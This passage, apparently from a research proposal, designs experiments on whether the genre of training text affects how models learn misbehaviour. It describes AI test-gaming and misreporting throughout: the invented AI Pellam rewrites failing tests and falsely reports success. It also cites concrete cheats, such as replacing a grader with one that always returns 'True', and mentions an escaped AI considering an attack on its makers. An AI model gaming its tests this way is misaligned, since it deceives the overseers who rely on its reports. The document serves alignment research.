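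This somewhat supports the view that stories teach a model roles. Novels seem to portray people who want things, guess at each other's intentions and act when the stakes are high, which is roughly the situation in the blackmail test. However, Roland and So describe only the passages with the largest gains, so it is unclear how much a typical passage from these novels would differ. Many of the novels were probably romances and fantasies, in which high-stakes moments are common.

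Nonfiction might have taught the model many of the same things. An encyclopedia hardly ever uses "you" or reports a conversation, but interviews, letters and forum posts do. Roland and So ask how novels compare with newspapers and Reddit, but they tested novels only against Wikipedia.

The comparison can't show whether novels make a model behave badly, because BERT has no Assistant that could misbehave and Roland and So didn't separate novels about hostile machines from the rest. But the results suggest that a developer who removed all novels to keep out stories about murderous computers might also make the model somewhat worse at following people and their intentions, unless other text full of conversation could replace the novels.

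## Writing the same events in different genres

The novels and encyclopedia articles used to train the two versions of BERT described different events, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the models came from genre. To measure the effect of genre, an experimenter has to write about the same events in each genre. Most of the techniques for this come from the studies of planted facts, stories and cheating. Researchers have tested these techniques only separately and mostly for other purposes, so combining them into one design is a proposal.

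### One incident in four versions

Suppose the incident involves Pellam, an invented AI coding system. The experimenter starts with a sheet of events and motives:

1. A port authority asks Pellam to repair a program that calculates docking fees.
2. Pellam's repair fails three of the program's 40 tests.
3. Pellam wants the job marked complete, so it rewrites the three tests to pass whatever the program does.
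4. Pellam reports that all 40 tests pass and leaves out the change.
5. The next morning an engineer compares two versions of the test file and finds it.
6. The port authority takes Pellam off the job and calls its report dishonest.

Real models do much the same. Hu and colleagues print an answer in which a trained model replaces the function that grades its code with one that always returns "True". The incident is also ordinary enough to suit any genre, whereas a research summary of a robot uprising would look like fiction even if written soberly.

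The versions differ in whether they present the events as fact or fiction and whether they narrate or explain them, giving four combinations.

| Version | Presented as | Arrangement | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported case history | Fact | Narrative | By four o'clock three of the forty tests were still failing, and Pellam wanted the job marked complete. It rewrote those three so that they would always pass, then told the port authority that all forty had passed. |
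| Research summary | Fact | Exposition | An AI coding system, Pellam, rewrote three failing tests out of forty so that they would always pass, and reported that all forty had passed. Its motive was to have the job marked complete. |
| Short story | Fiction | Narrative | Both moons were up by the time Pellam ran the tests again. Three of the forty still failed, and it wanted the job marked complete, so it rewrote those three to pass forever and told the port authority that all forty had passed. |
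| Encyclopedia entry about an invented world | Fiction | Exposition | Pellam: coding system of the port authority at Sund, under the two moons. It rewrote three failing tests out of forty so that they would always pass, and reported that all forty had passed, in order to have the job marked complete. |

The encyclopedia entry has to be written as if the invented world were real, like the appendix to a fantasy novel. If it called Pellam a character in a book, it would be a factual plot summary.

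### What each comparison isolates

The experimenter trains a separate copy of a model on each version and measures how often each copy cheats. The table shows what the comparisons would isolate, using invented rates of 5% after research summaries, 7% after encyclopedia entries, 8% after case histories and 14% after short stories.

| Comparison | Same in both | Different | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
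| Case history and short story | Narrative | Fact or fiction | 6 points |
| Research summary and encyclopedia entry | Exposition | Fact or fiction | 2 points |
| Research summary and case history | Presented as fact | Exposition or narrative | 3 points |
| Encyclopedia entry and short story | Presented as fiction | Exposition or narrative | 7 points |
| Research summary and short story | Neither | Both | 9 points |

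People who argue about whether science fiction or safety research does more harm usually have the last comparison in mind, and it is the least informative of the five. The full design splits its 9 points into three parts. Fiction accounts for 2 points when the text explains, and narrative accounts for 3 when the text is factual. The other 4 appear only when a text is both fictional and narrative. Statisticians call that remainder the interaction:

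(short story − case history) − (encyclopedia entry − research summary) = 6 − 2 = 4.

Competing ideas about what models learn from text predict different results. If models learn roles from stories, the short story and the case history should have the larger effects, and those effects should be similar. If models learn beliefs from text that appears to report facts, the case history and the research summary should have the larger effects. If only the pairing of AI with cheating matters, the four rates should be about equal.

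### From a list of events to four texts

The experimenter should finish the sheet before any writing starts. Hu and colleagues ended up with unequal sets of documents because they added facts to one list to reinforce a point. The template that Tice and colleagues gave their writing models had fields for the situation, the action taken, the action not taken and a few topics. It had no field for how the episode ended, whether anyone punished the AI or what anyone thought of its conduct. The writing models supplied these details themselves, and the sample documents vary in how harshly they judge the AI. A sheet for comparing genres needs fields for all three.

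One incident isn't enough, because a model trained on thousands of retellings might learn only about Pellam and the port. Published pipelines show how to generate documents in bulk. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognized a test. They invented a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models have this habit, and described the habit and its background in 11 key facts. For each fact, GPT-4.1 proposed 75 types of document and 40 ideas per type, then wrote up to ten documents per idea. This produced 164,470 documents, or about 90 million tokens.

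An experiment on genre can't branch by document type in that way, because its arms compare document types. Most of the variety has to come from the incidents. For its sabotage experiment, *Story Imprinting* drew from 140 everyday tasks and 384 character names. Combining lists of tasks, cheats, discoveries and punishments would yield thousands of different sheets. Some of the cheats can come from existing experiments, such as Jose and Stastny's, where a model could end the program before any test ran or recognize each test and return the expected answer. Each arm can still use several formats, such as ten kinds of case history in one and ten kinds of short story in another, as long as every arm has the same number.

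#### Adding the genre last

*Story Imprinting* filled in its characters' universities last because a writing model might give a character a high income or a home in Boston if told that the character went to MIT. Similarly, a writing model given the words "science fiction" along with "AI" might well make the AI more cunning and the stakes higher. So a model that has not been told the planned genres should first turn each sheet into a plain account containing every event. Another model can then rewrite that account four times.

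Developers already rewrite text this way on a large scale. *MAGA* (Hao, Shen and Li, 2025) describes a ByteDance pipeline that expanded 195 billion tokens of educational web text to 770 billion. A small model chose five pairings of genre and audience for each document and wrote a version for each pairing. A beginner's guide to first aid, for example, might become one text for medical students and another for office workers.

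Their quality check is too loose for an experiment on genre, however. A judge scored each rewrite from 1 to 5, and its instructions let a rewrite omit or add information, even material far from the point of the original, without losing marks. More than 92% of rewrites scored 3 or better. This suits a company that wants more varied training text, but matched texts need nearly the opposite rule, under which a version with an extra or missing event should fail.

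*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) includes narrower rewriting instructions. One turns figurative prose into literal prose, or the reverse, while preserving the meaning. An experimenter could use it to produce a report in figurative prose and a story in literal prose, and test whether imagery matters more than fiction does. Another turns loose, digressive text into concise, ordered text, which is close to turning narrative into exposition. It also shortens the text, so an experimenter who used it unchanged would vary length along with structure.

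#### Matching the wording and the length

The AI's name, the outcome, the punishment and the moral comment should be the same in all four versions of an incident. The simplest method is to leave blanks for them and fill in identical words at the end. "The port authority called the report dishonest" fits a case history, a research summary, an encyclopedia entry or the narration of a short story. The comment should vary between incidents, or the model may just learn that sentence. All four versions should also show the cheating in equal detail, for instance by including the altered line of code and Pellam's exact report, so that the short story isn't the only one that demonstrates how to cheat.

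Slocum and colleagues generated documents averaging about 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, which leaves little room for a story. At 1,000 tokens per document, four versions each of 40,000 incidents would take 160 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 on 20 million tokens with an inexpensive model, so at that rate the writing might cost around $640, plus the cost of any documents the experimenter discards.

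Tice and colleagues noticed a problem with matching length: scenery in fiction leaves less room for what the AI does. One solution is to give the other versions an equal amount of irrelevant detail, such as the port's traffic figures or the history of its fees. All four versions then have the same number of tokens and cheating acts, though the reports will seem slightly padded. Key terms need matching too, so the experimenter would count words such as "AI", "test" and "dishonest" in each version and compare the counts.

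### Checking that only the genre differs

To check the content, the experimenter can give a judge one finished text and a blank copy of the sheet, and ask it to fill in the events, motive, outcome, punishment and comment. A program then compares the answers with the original sheet. *Story Imprinting* dropped a story if either of two judges objected, and the same rule would work here. If one version of an incident fails, the experimenter should drop all four. Otherwise the short-story arm might lose the incidents that are hard to tell as stories, and the arms would no longer cover the same events.

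The model that judges the text should not be the one that wrote it, since a model may miss additions that it tends to make itself. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of whether rewriting by language models hides an author's native language, followed this rule. A classifier built on Google's Gemma 3 assessed the abstracts that Alibaba's Qwen3 had rewritten, and one built on Qwen3 assessed those that Gemma 3 had rewritten.

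Other judges, preferably including some people, should check the genre. They read each text without knowing which arm it belongs to, then say whether it presents its events as real or invented and whether it mainly narrates or explains. They should be right nearly every time. If they often mistake the fictional encyclopedia entry for a real one, it needs stronger signs of fiction.

An experimenter can use a classifier to look for differences too subtle for a judge reading one text at a time. The experimenter trains it to predict which version each text came from, using only the sheets that the judges filled in. With four equally common versions, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Accuracy of 40% on new sheets would mean that the content differs between genres, and the fields that the classifier relied on would show where. For example, the judges might have recorded a crueler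 motive for the short stories.

A program that separates texts into content and style may not be a reliable way to confirm that only the style differs. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports an attempt at this separation with news headlines that did not work very well. The "style" the program learned was mostly the grammatical structure of a sentence. In its training examples, a headline about Queen Camilla as "a mom of 2" has the same style as one about a professor who is "a mentor of 10". Two texts of the same genre can have quite different sentence patterns, so such a program could report a difference in style between two news stories and miss the resemblance between a novel and a short story.

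Comparing word frequencies will catch some unintended differences between the two arms. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. As a result, a trained model asked whether it had any surprising beliefs often named the planted fact. If the case histories call Pellam's conduct astonishing and the short stories don't, the arms differ in expressed surprise as well as in genre.

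### What resists matching

Unlike a story, a report that describes a character's thoughts has to explain how anyone knows them. One science fiction passage from Tice and colleagues is the monologue of an AI that has escaped human oversight. The AI considers attacking its makers before they can act, then decides to examine its own goals first. A textbook chapter from the same set, about an AI that finds a security gap, lists five reasons to report the gap and then the drawbacks of exploiting it.

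A culprit's thoughts are easier to match across genres when the culprit is an AI than when it is a human, because many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a report can quote it. "The job counts as complete when the tests pass" could appear word for word as Pellam's thought in the short story and as a line from its log in the case history. But a careful report would add that written reasoning may not reflect what produced an action, while a story's narrator usually presents a character's thoughts as fact. An experimenter who removes this caveat from the report, or adds it to the story, removes part of the difference between the genres.

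Evidence is also hard to keep the same across genres. Every version can include the engineer's comparison of the two files, as a scene in one and a sentence on method in another. Real precedents are harder to fit into every version. The invented magazine feature from Jose and Stastny, for example, opens with a real 2016 demonstration by OpenAI, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect bonus points. Such references would lead a model to associate the text with true reports of cheating, but only in the factual arms, so it is safest to leave them out of all four versions. The reports can probably leave out their invented experts too, since Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of a source made little difference.

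The model may also miss the signs that a text is fiction. Before training, the experimenter can show it samples and ask whether the events in them really happened. If it can't tell, fact and fiction are the same condition for that model. Even if it recognizes fiction when asked, it may not learn from it differently. Models trained on documents labeled false tend to believe the content anyway, a pattern researchers call negation neglect. The check helps interpret a finding of no difference, because it shows whether the model missed the signs or recognized them and learned the same thing anyway. The model is most likely to miss them in the encyclopedia entry, since two moons are easy to overlook in an otherwise ordinary reference article.

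Setting the fiction on a moon also adds a difference besides genre, because moons are far from the offices where AI assistants work. Some of the fiction should take place in an ordinary port. A short story's title, dialogue and access to characters' thoughts can still mark it as fiction, but the encyclopedia entry would need an explicit frame, such as a heading that places it in the appendix to a novel.

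Using a single model to write every genre can also make them sound alike. Kutasov and colleagues told their writing model never to use the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah or Emily, apparently because it overused them. Hao and colleagues had to delete stock phrases such as "Please note that". Tice and colleagues used six writing models. An experimenter comparing genres could also use several, provided that the same model writes all four versions of each incident, so that each model's habits are spread evenly over the arms. Generated stories would still not read like published ones, so the result would apply most directly to machine-written genres. Human writers could work from a few hundred of the same sheets to test whether it extends to human-written text.

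Matching can also go too far. *Story Imprinting* points out that filling in blanks works only when a difference is a few words, such as the name of a university, and can't change a character from helpful to sarcastic. Changing the genre also takes more than swapping a few words. A short story with the same padding, flat moral and list of events as a research summary may hardly be a story. A second, looser set would help, in which a model gets the sheet and the genre and writes freely, subject only to the check on events. If both sets give the same result, excessive matching probably didn't cause it. If only the looser set shows a difference, the cause may be something the strict matching removed, such as suspense or scenery.

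### A label as a third factor

So far, only the text itself shows whether it is fact or fiction. A label can also show this, and an experimenter can vary it separately from the text. One label might read "From a collection of short stories" and another "From a collection of true accounts". They are about the same length, and neither mentions AI or cheating. Each label goes on every version, so some case histories are labeled as stories and some short stories as true accounts. Together with unlabeled texts, this makes twelve arms.

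The mismatched texts separate the effect of how a text is written from the effect of its label. If a case history labeled as a story has the same effect on the model as an unlabeled short story, the model is relying on the label, and if it has the same effect as an unlabeled case history, the model is ignoring the label. The experimenter could reduce the number of training arms from twelve to eight by labeling only the two narrative versions, which include the disputed genre.

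Calling a text a story is a milder claim than calling it false, so a model that ignores warnings may well ignore a story label too. Labels can also affect behavior in a different way. Slocum and colleagues put a tag on their synthetic documents, which made the model less likely to bring up the planted fact in ordinary conversation, where there was no tag. Similarly, a model trained on labeled stories might cheat less in tests just because the tests have no label, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had discounted the text as fiction. The label for true accounts guards against this mistake, since its absence from the tests should have the same effect. Comparing the two labels therefore matters more than comparing labeled with unlabeled text.

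## Controls, measurements and the number of training runs

The four matched versions of each incident let an experimenter compare genres, but a difference between genres wouldn't prove that the misbehavior in the texts caused it. A model trained on short stories might cheat more than one trained on research summaries because training on a lot of fiction makes it follow instructions less carefully, whatever the stories describe. To rule this out, the experimenter needs additional arms trained on texts in which no AI misbehaves.

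### Control arms

| Added text | Arms | Explanation that the arms help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The model would have misbehaved anyway |
| Unrelated text of the same dose | 1 | Extra training on any text has this effect |
| An AI doing harmless work, in each genre | 4 | The genre alone, or AI as a subject, is responsible |
| An AI that could cheat and doesn't, in each genre | 4 | Any mention of cheating is enough, whatever the AI chooses |
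| An AI that cheats, in each genre | 4 | None (these are the arms under study) |

The arm without added text isn't a sufficient baseline because further training can itself do damage, as the experiment with Moltbook and Reddit posts showed. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested models that others had deliberately trained to have a bad or odd trait. Most had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. Some also brought up their training documents for no reason. In one set of models, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned PRISM-4, a fictional AI from the documents, or the fictional lab that built it. Some readers thought "fried" was too strong, since nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow exact instructions as well as before.

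*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this kind of damage in its shipping experiment, in which AI clerks followed either a charter or the lowest price. Some models trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text. However, ordinary text still differs from machine-written text. A stricter control would use generated documents in all four genres about a subject unrelated to AI, such as church organ repair.

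One experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows how a comparison with the original model can mislead. Characters in the stories argued about whether to put future generations ahead of people alive today, and those with ties to elite universities took the side of the future. GPT-4.1 favored future-focused charities 16.3% of the time before training on these stories and 71.8% afterward. But a control model, trained on stories that assigned the universities at random, favored them 69.2% of the time. The link between universities and opinions did matter, since the rate was only 44.8% when the elite characters took the other side, but most of the rise occurred without it.

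The harmless arms do this job for each genre. In them, Pellam repairs the port's program, all 40 tests pass, and it reports that they do. The experimenter then subtracts the rate of cheating in each harmless arm from the rate in the matching cheating arm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models cheat 14% of the time after stories of cheating and 9% after harmless stories, and 5% and 4% after the two kinds of research summary. The raw gap between the genres is 9 points, but the gap that depends on the misbehavior is only

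(14 − 9) − (5 − 4) = 4 points.

In the last set of arms, Pellam faces the same three failing tests, leaves them alone and reports that 37 of 40 pass. These arms separate the effect of the AI's choice from the effect of cheating as a subject. OpenAI found that documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs each improved a model on some tests. But it had no arm in which AIs just did their jobs, so it couldn't tell whether the moral dilemmas mattered or whether any text about AI would have worked. Kutasov and colleagues used stories about admirable AIs but none about bad ones.

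### What to measure

#### Whether the model believes the events happened

A model could learn that an AI altered some tests at a port, or only that somebody wrote a story about it. Slocum and colleagues judge belief by three properties. A belief should be general, meaning that the model uses it in tasks that never mention it. For example, they asked a model trained on the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment. The belief should also be robust, meaning that it survives argument. Finally, the model should represent it internally the way it represents true statements, which they checked with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

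For the Pellam incident, the experimenter could ask the model to draft a contract between a port and an AI supplier and see whether it adds a clause about tampering with tests. Several tests are necessary because they can give different results. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. The experimenter should also count refusals separately. Trained models declined to answer about 20% of the time on claims about recent events, because the events happened after their training data ended.

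The belief test also checks whether the model takes the factual versions as fact. A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that a good model should recognize generated articles as fabricated, partly because nothing else in its training text refers to them. If so, the experiment would compare two kinds of fiction instead of fact and fiction.

#### What it expects of AIs in general

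Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that asking a model how it would behave, such as whether it would cheat, reveals little about that model. They asked models from six companies to predict their own behavior in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between predictions and behavior was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well, at 0.28. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

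Experimenters should ask a model about AIs in general to find out what it expects of them, and treat the answer as a result in its own right. The answer can't replace a test of the model's own behavior, because a model might expect more cheating from AIs after reading reports of misbehavior and still not cheat more itself.

#### What it does

The behavioral tests should vary in how closely they resemble the training text. A close test might give the model a different program with faulty tests, a more distant one might involve an expense report, and the most distant might tempt it to frame a colleague. In at least some tests, the model should work as an agent with files and tools, because Baines and colleagues found that models with very different behavior looked alike in chat.

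Experiments should also vary the strength of the temptation, since two arms might look the same under a mild temptation and differ under a strong one. Baines and colleagues set a price difference between the charter's crew and the cheapest one, then raised it. As the difference grew, models trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew, while those trained with 2% contrary examples chose it less often. In a programming test, the experimenter could change how much depends on passing.

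A model may also learn a planted fact and fail to use it. Apollo Research's *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes models that answered direct questions about planted facts correctly but acted as if they had never seen them. Making the documents resemble the test helped, and so did putting the test prompt at the start of each document. An experiment on genre can't use either method with its held-out tests, because they would no longer be held out. But it can report recall alongside behavior, so that readers can tell a model that never learned about the cheating from one that learned about it and behaved well.

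#### Whether it suspects a test

A model that notices a test may behave better during it, so a difference in cheating between arms means little if the arms also differ in how often the model notices. Donnelly and colleagues describe three ways to check whether a model has noticed: asking it, looking for remarks about tests in its written reasoning, and reading its internal activity.

Asking a model whether it was being tested and counting its unprompted remarks about testing can give opposite results. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Remarks in the reasoning therefore give only a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test. Internal activity isn't yet a dependable alternative.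 Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes and two other kinds of method on their model that marks suspected tests with a § sign, and none predicted the sign reliably. Experimenters should use at least two of these three checks and be wary of any conclusion that depends on only one.

#### The same again after post-training

Researchers should repeat all these measurements after conversation training and after reinforcement learning, because the kind of post-training can change the result. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the charter raised one model's charter-following by 34% when later training used sample answers, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

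### How many runs each arm needs

The misalignment scores in the research note on documents with warnings give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. They were 0.062 and 0.142 for the two runs without warnings, and 0.147 and 0.073 for the two with them. The spread follows in four steps:

1. The averages of the two pairs are 0.102 and 0.110.
2. In the first pair, each score is 0.040 from its average, and the two squared distances add up to 0.0032. In the second, each is 0.037 away, and the squares add up to about 0.0027.
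3. Each pair contains only one independent difference, so the pooled variance is the total, 0.0059, divided by 2, or about 0.0030.
4. The square root of that is the pooled standard deviation, about 0.055.

The number of runs per arm, n, then depends on this standard deviation, s, and on the smallest difference worth detecting, d:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a difference of 0.05,

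n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.055 / 0.05)² = 2 × 3.08² ≈ 19.

Two runs per arm were therefore far too few. Halving d quadruples the required n. Averaging over narrative and exposition to compare fiction with fact needs half as many runs per arm as comparing two single arms. Estimating an interaction, or a gap with the harmless arms subtracted, needs twice as many because the noise of four arms adds up.

| Difference to detect | Fiction against fact, averaged | One version against another | Interaction, or gap after subtracting controls |
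|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.025 | 38 | 76 | 152 |

All these numbers rest on only four training runs, a very weak basis. From those scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.34, and the estimate of 19 runs could be anything from 5 to more than 700. According to *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, even six runs give such numbers only to within an order of magnitude. In that study, the number of seeds needed for one comparison fell from five to one when the researchers used more training data. An experimenter should therefore start with a pilot in the same setup as the main experiment. Ten runs of a single arm would give the standard deviation to within a factor of about 0.7 to 1.8.

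#### Runs and questions

Asking each model more questions doesn't solve this problem, because it makes that model's score more precise without showing what another training run would produce. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran into this problem in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* after weeks of comparing ways to train models to reason in Greek. They repeated one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. They calculated that confirming their largest effect would have taken about 11 seeds per arm, and a smaller one about 40, and they didn't have the resources for either.

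A few runs can be enough if the effect is large. In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, all four runs with documents scored higher than all five without them. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest together, so chance alone would produce this result about 0.8% of the time. With two runs per arm, there are only six ways to divide the scores. Even a perfect separation would happen by chance one time in six, so no result could pass the usual 5% threshold on this test.

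### Where to add the text

A full experiment has 14 arms and would take 266 runs at 19 runs per arm. At about 20,000 H100-hours per pretraining run, that is 5.3 million H100-hours, or more than seven months on a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

Adding the text at the end takes far less compute, because every arm can start from the same pretrained model. Tice and colleagues added an extra billion-token stage after midtraining. If compute is proportional to tokens, that stage takes about 36 chip-hours, and conversation training on 4 billion tokens would add about 145. All 266 runs would then take about 48,000 chip-hours, less than two and a half pretraining runs.

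The documents should come before conversation training. According to the Apollo notes, models trained on them after post-training lose some general ability, and some fail to end their answers and continue into random text. One open model did this in 2% to 10% of its answers. A commenter on the notes reported that a model that received its documents between pretraining and conversation training acted on them without losing ability.

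With late insertion, the model has already learned from a great many novels and news reports. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more batch of each, and it doesn't measure how the model came to treat them differently. Timing can even reverse an effect, as it did in the small models trained on text about misaligned AIs. Because every arm shares one pretrained model, the results also might not hold for another. Repeating the main comparison on two or three base models would address this last problem.

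For the others, the experimenter could do a few pretraining runs after the smaller experiment had shown which genres differ most. Three runs for each of two genres would take 120,000 chip-hours. So few runs could detect only a large effect, but they would show whether its direction was the same as in the smaller experiment.

### A tracer for each genre

Experimenters can use fewer training runs by training one model on all the genres and giving the AI in each genre a different harmless habit, as *Story Imprinting* did with rival characters. For example, when somebody says they are confused, the AI could mention otters in the short stories, octopuses in the case histories, herons in the research summaries and badgers in the encyclopedia entries. After training, the experimenters tell the Assistant that they are confused and count how often it mentions each animal.

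As in *Story Imprinting*, the experimenter then swaps the habits around. Four models are enough for each animal to appear once in each genre. Here is how the rotation works with only two genres and invented rates:

| Model | Short stories | Research summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | Otters, 40% | Herons, 20% |
| B | Herons, 30% | Otters, 30% |
| Average | 35% | 25% |

Model A alone suggests a 20-point gap between the genres, and model B alone suggests none. Averaged across the two models, the gap is 10 points. The animals also differ by 10 points, with otters averaging 35% and herons 25%.

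The design needs fewer runs because some of the random variation between runs affects both genres alike. A seed that makes a model unusually quick to pick up habits, for example, raises both rates and mostly leaves the gap between them unchanged. If four fifths of the variance between runs were shared in this way, about 4 models would be enough, compared with 38 in a two-arm comparison. The shared fraction is unknown, so the experimenter should measure it in a pilot. The experimenter should also use several sets of habits, in case the result depends on one of them.

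*Story Imprinting* had to discard some answers in which the model wrote descriptive prose instead of a normal reply. Discarding answers is a problem when comparing genres, though it wasn't when comparing characters, because such answers would come mostly from habits the model learned from the stories. Removing them would make the stories' effect look weaker, so the experimenter should report the results with and without them.

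This design can show which genre passes habits to the Assistant more readily, whether the difference remains after post-training, and whether a prompt worded like a story brings out the habit from the stories. It is much less informative about misbehavior, because post-training is meant to remove deception but not remarks about otters, and it might remove deception learned from one genre more thoroughly than deception learned from another. The design also can't show whether adding a genre makes the model behave worse than leaving it out, because a single model is trained on all the genres.

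A single model could be trained on both stories and reports, with a different mild form of cheating in each. For example, the AI might delete failing tests in the stories and hard-code the expected answers in the reports. A second model would be trained with the methods swapped. The method each model later used would show which genre it had learned from. But any rise in a model's general willingness to cheat or deceive people would come from the whole mixture, so measuring each genre's effect on that willingness would still require separate models trained on each genre alone.

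### What each hypothesis predicts

The table lists what should happen if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Cheating texts with the largest effect | Effect of texts about an honest AI | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn roles | Short stories and case histories | Better conduct, mostly from the same two versions | Mainly in dramatic situations |
| Models learn beliefs about AI | Case histories and research summaries | Better conduct, mostly from the same two versions | In expectations of AIs, and in routine tasks |
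| Models learn know-how | All four equally | The same know-how, if the text explains the cheat | Only where the method works |
| Models associate AI with cheating | All four equally | Little benefit, and perhaps some harm | In all tests |
| The subject becomes more prominent | All four equally, and conduct improves | The same improvement | After post-training |

The case history is a poor test of the role explanation against the belief explanation, because both predict that it will have a large effect. Comparing the short story with the research summary is a better test, because the two explanations make opposite predictions about which does more harm. Both predict that the encyclopedia entry about an invented world will have little effect. If it made a model cheat as much as the other three texts did, association or know-how would be a more likely explanation.

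The belief test is needed to interpret a strong effect from the short stories. A model that ignores signs of fiction might come to believe that the stories' events happened, and that belief could cause the effect. If the model cheats more while consistently calling Pellam a character in a story, belief is an unlikely cause.

The arms trained on stories about honest AIs separate the last two explanations from the others. If stories of cheating and stories of honesty both improve conduct compared with harmless stories, the cause is probably the prominence of the subject. If only the cheating stories make conduct worse, the AI's choice in the stories matters. If the model learned how to cheat, the effects would be narrower. For example, it might alter tests more often but be no more likely to frame a colleague.

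A finding of no difference between genres would be informative only with enough runs. With 19 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.055, a measured gap of zero has a margin of error of about 0.035 either way. That result would make a large effect of genre very unlikely but would not rule out a small one.

The opposite danger is finding a difference by chance. Fourteen arms make 91 pairs, and at the 5% threshold four or five of these would be expected to appear different even if all the texts had the same effect. Before training anything, the experimenter should name the few comparisons that will decide the question, with the test and the stage of training for each. Blandfort and Pawar did something similar. They chose their prompts on one part of their data, stated their claims, and then tested them once on the rest.
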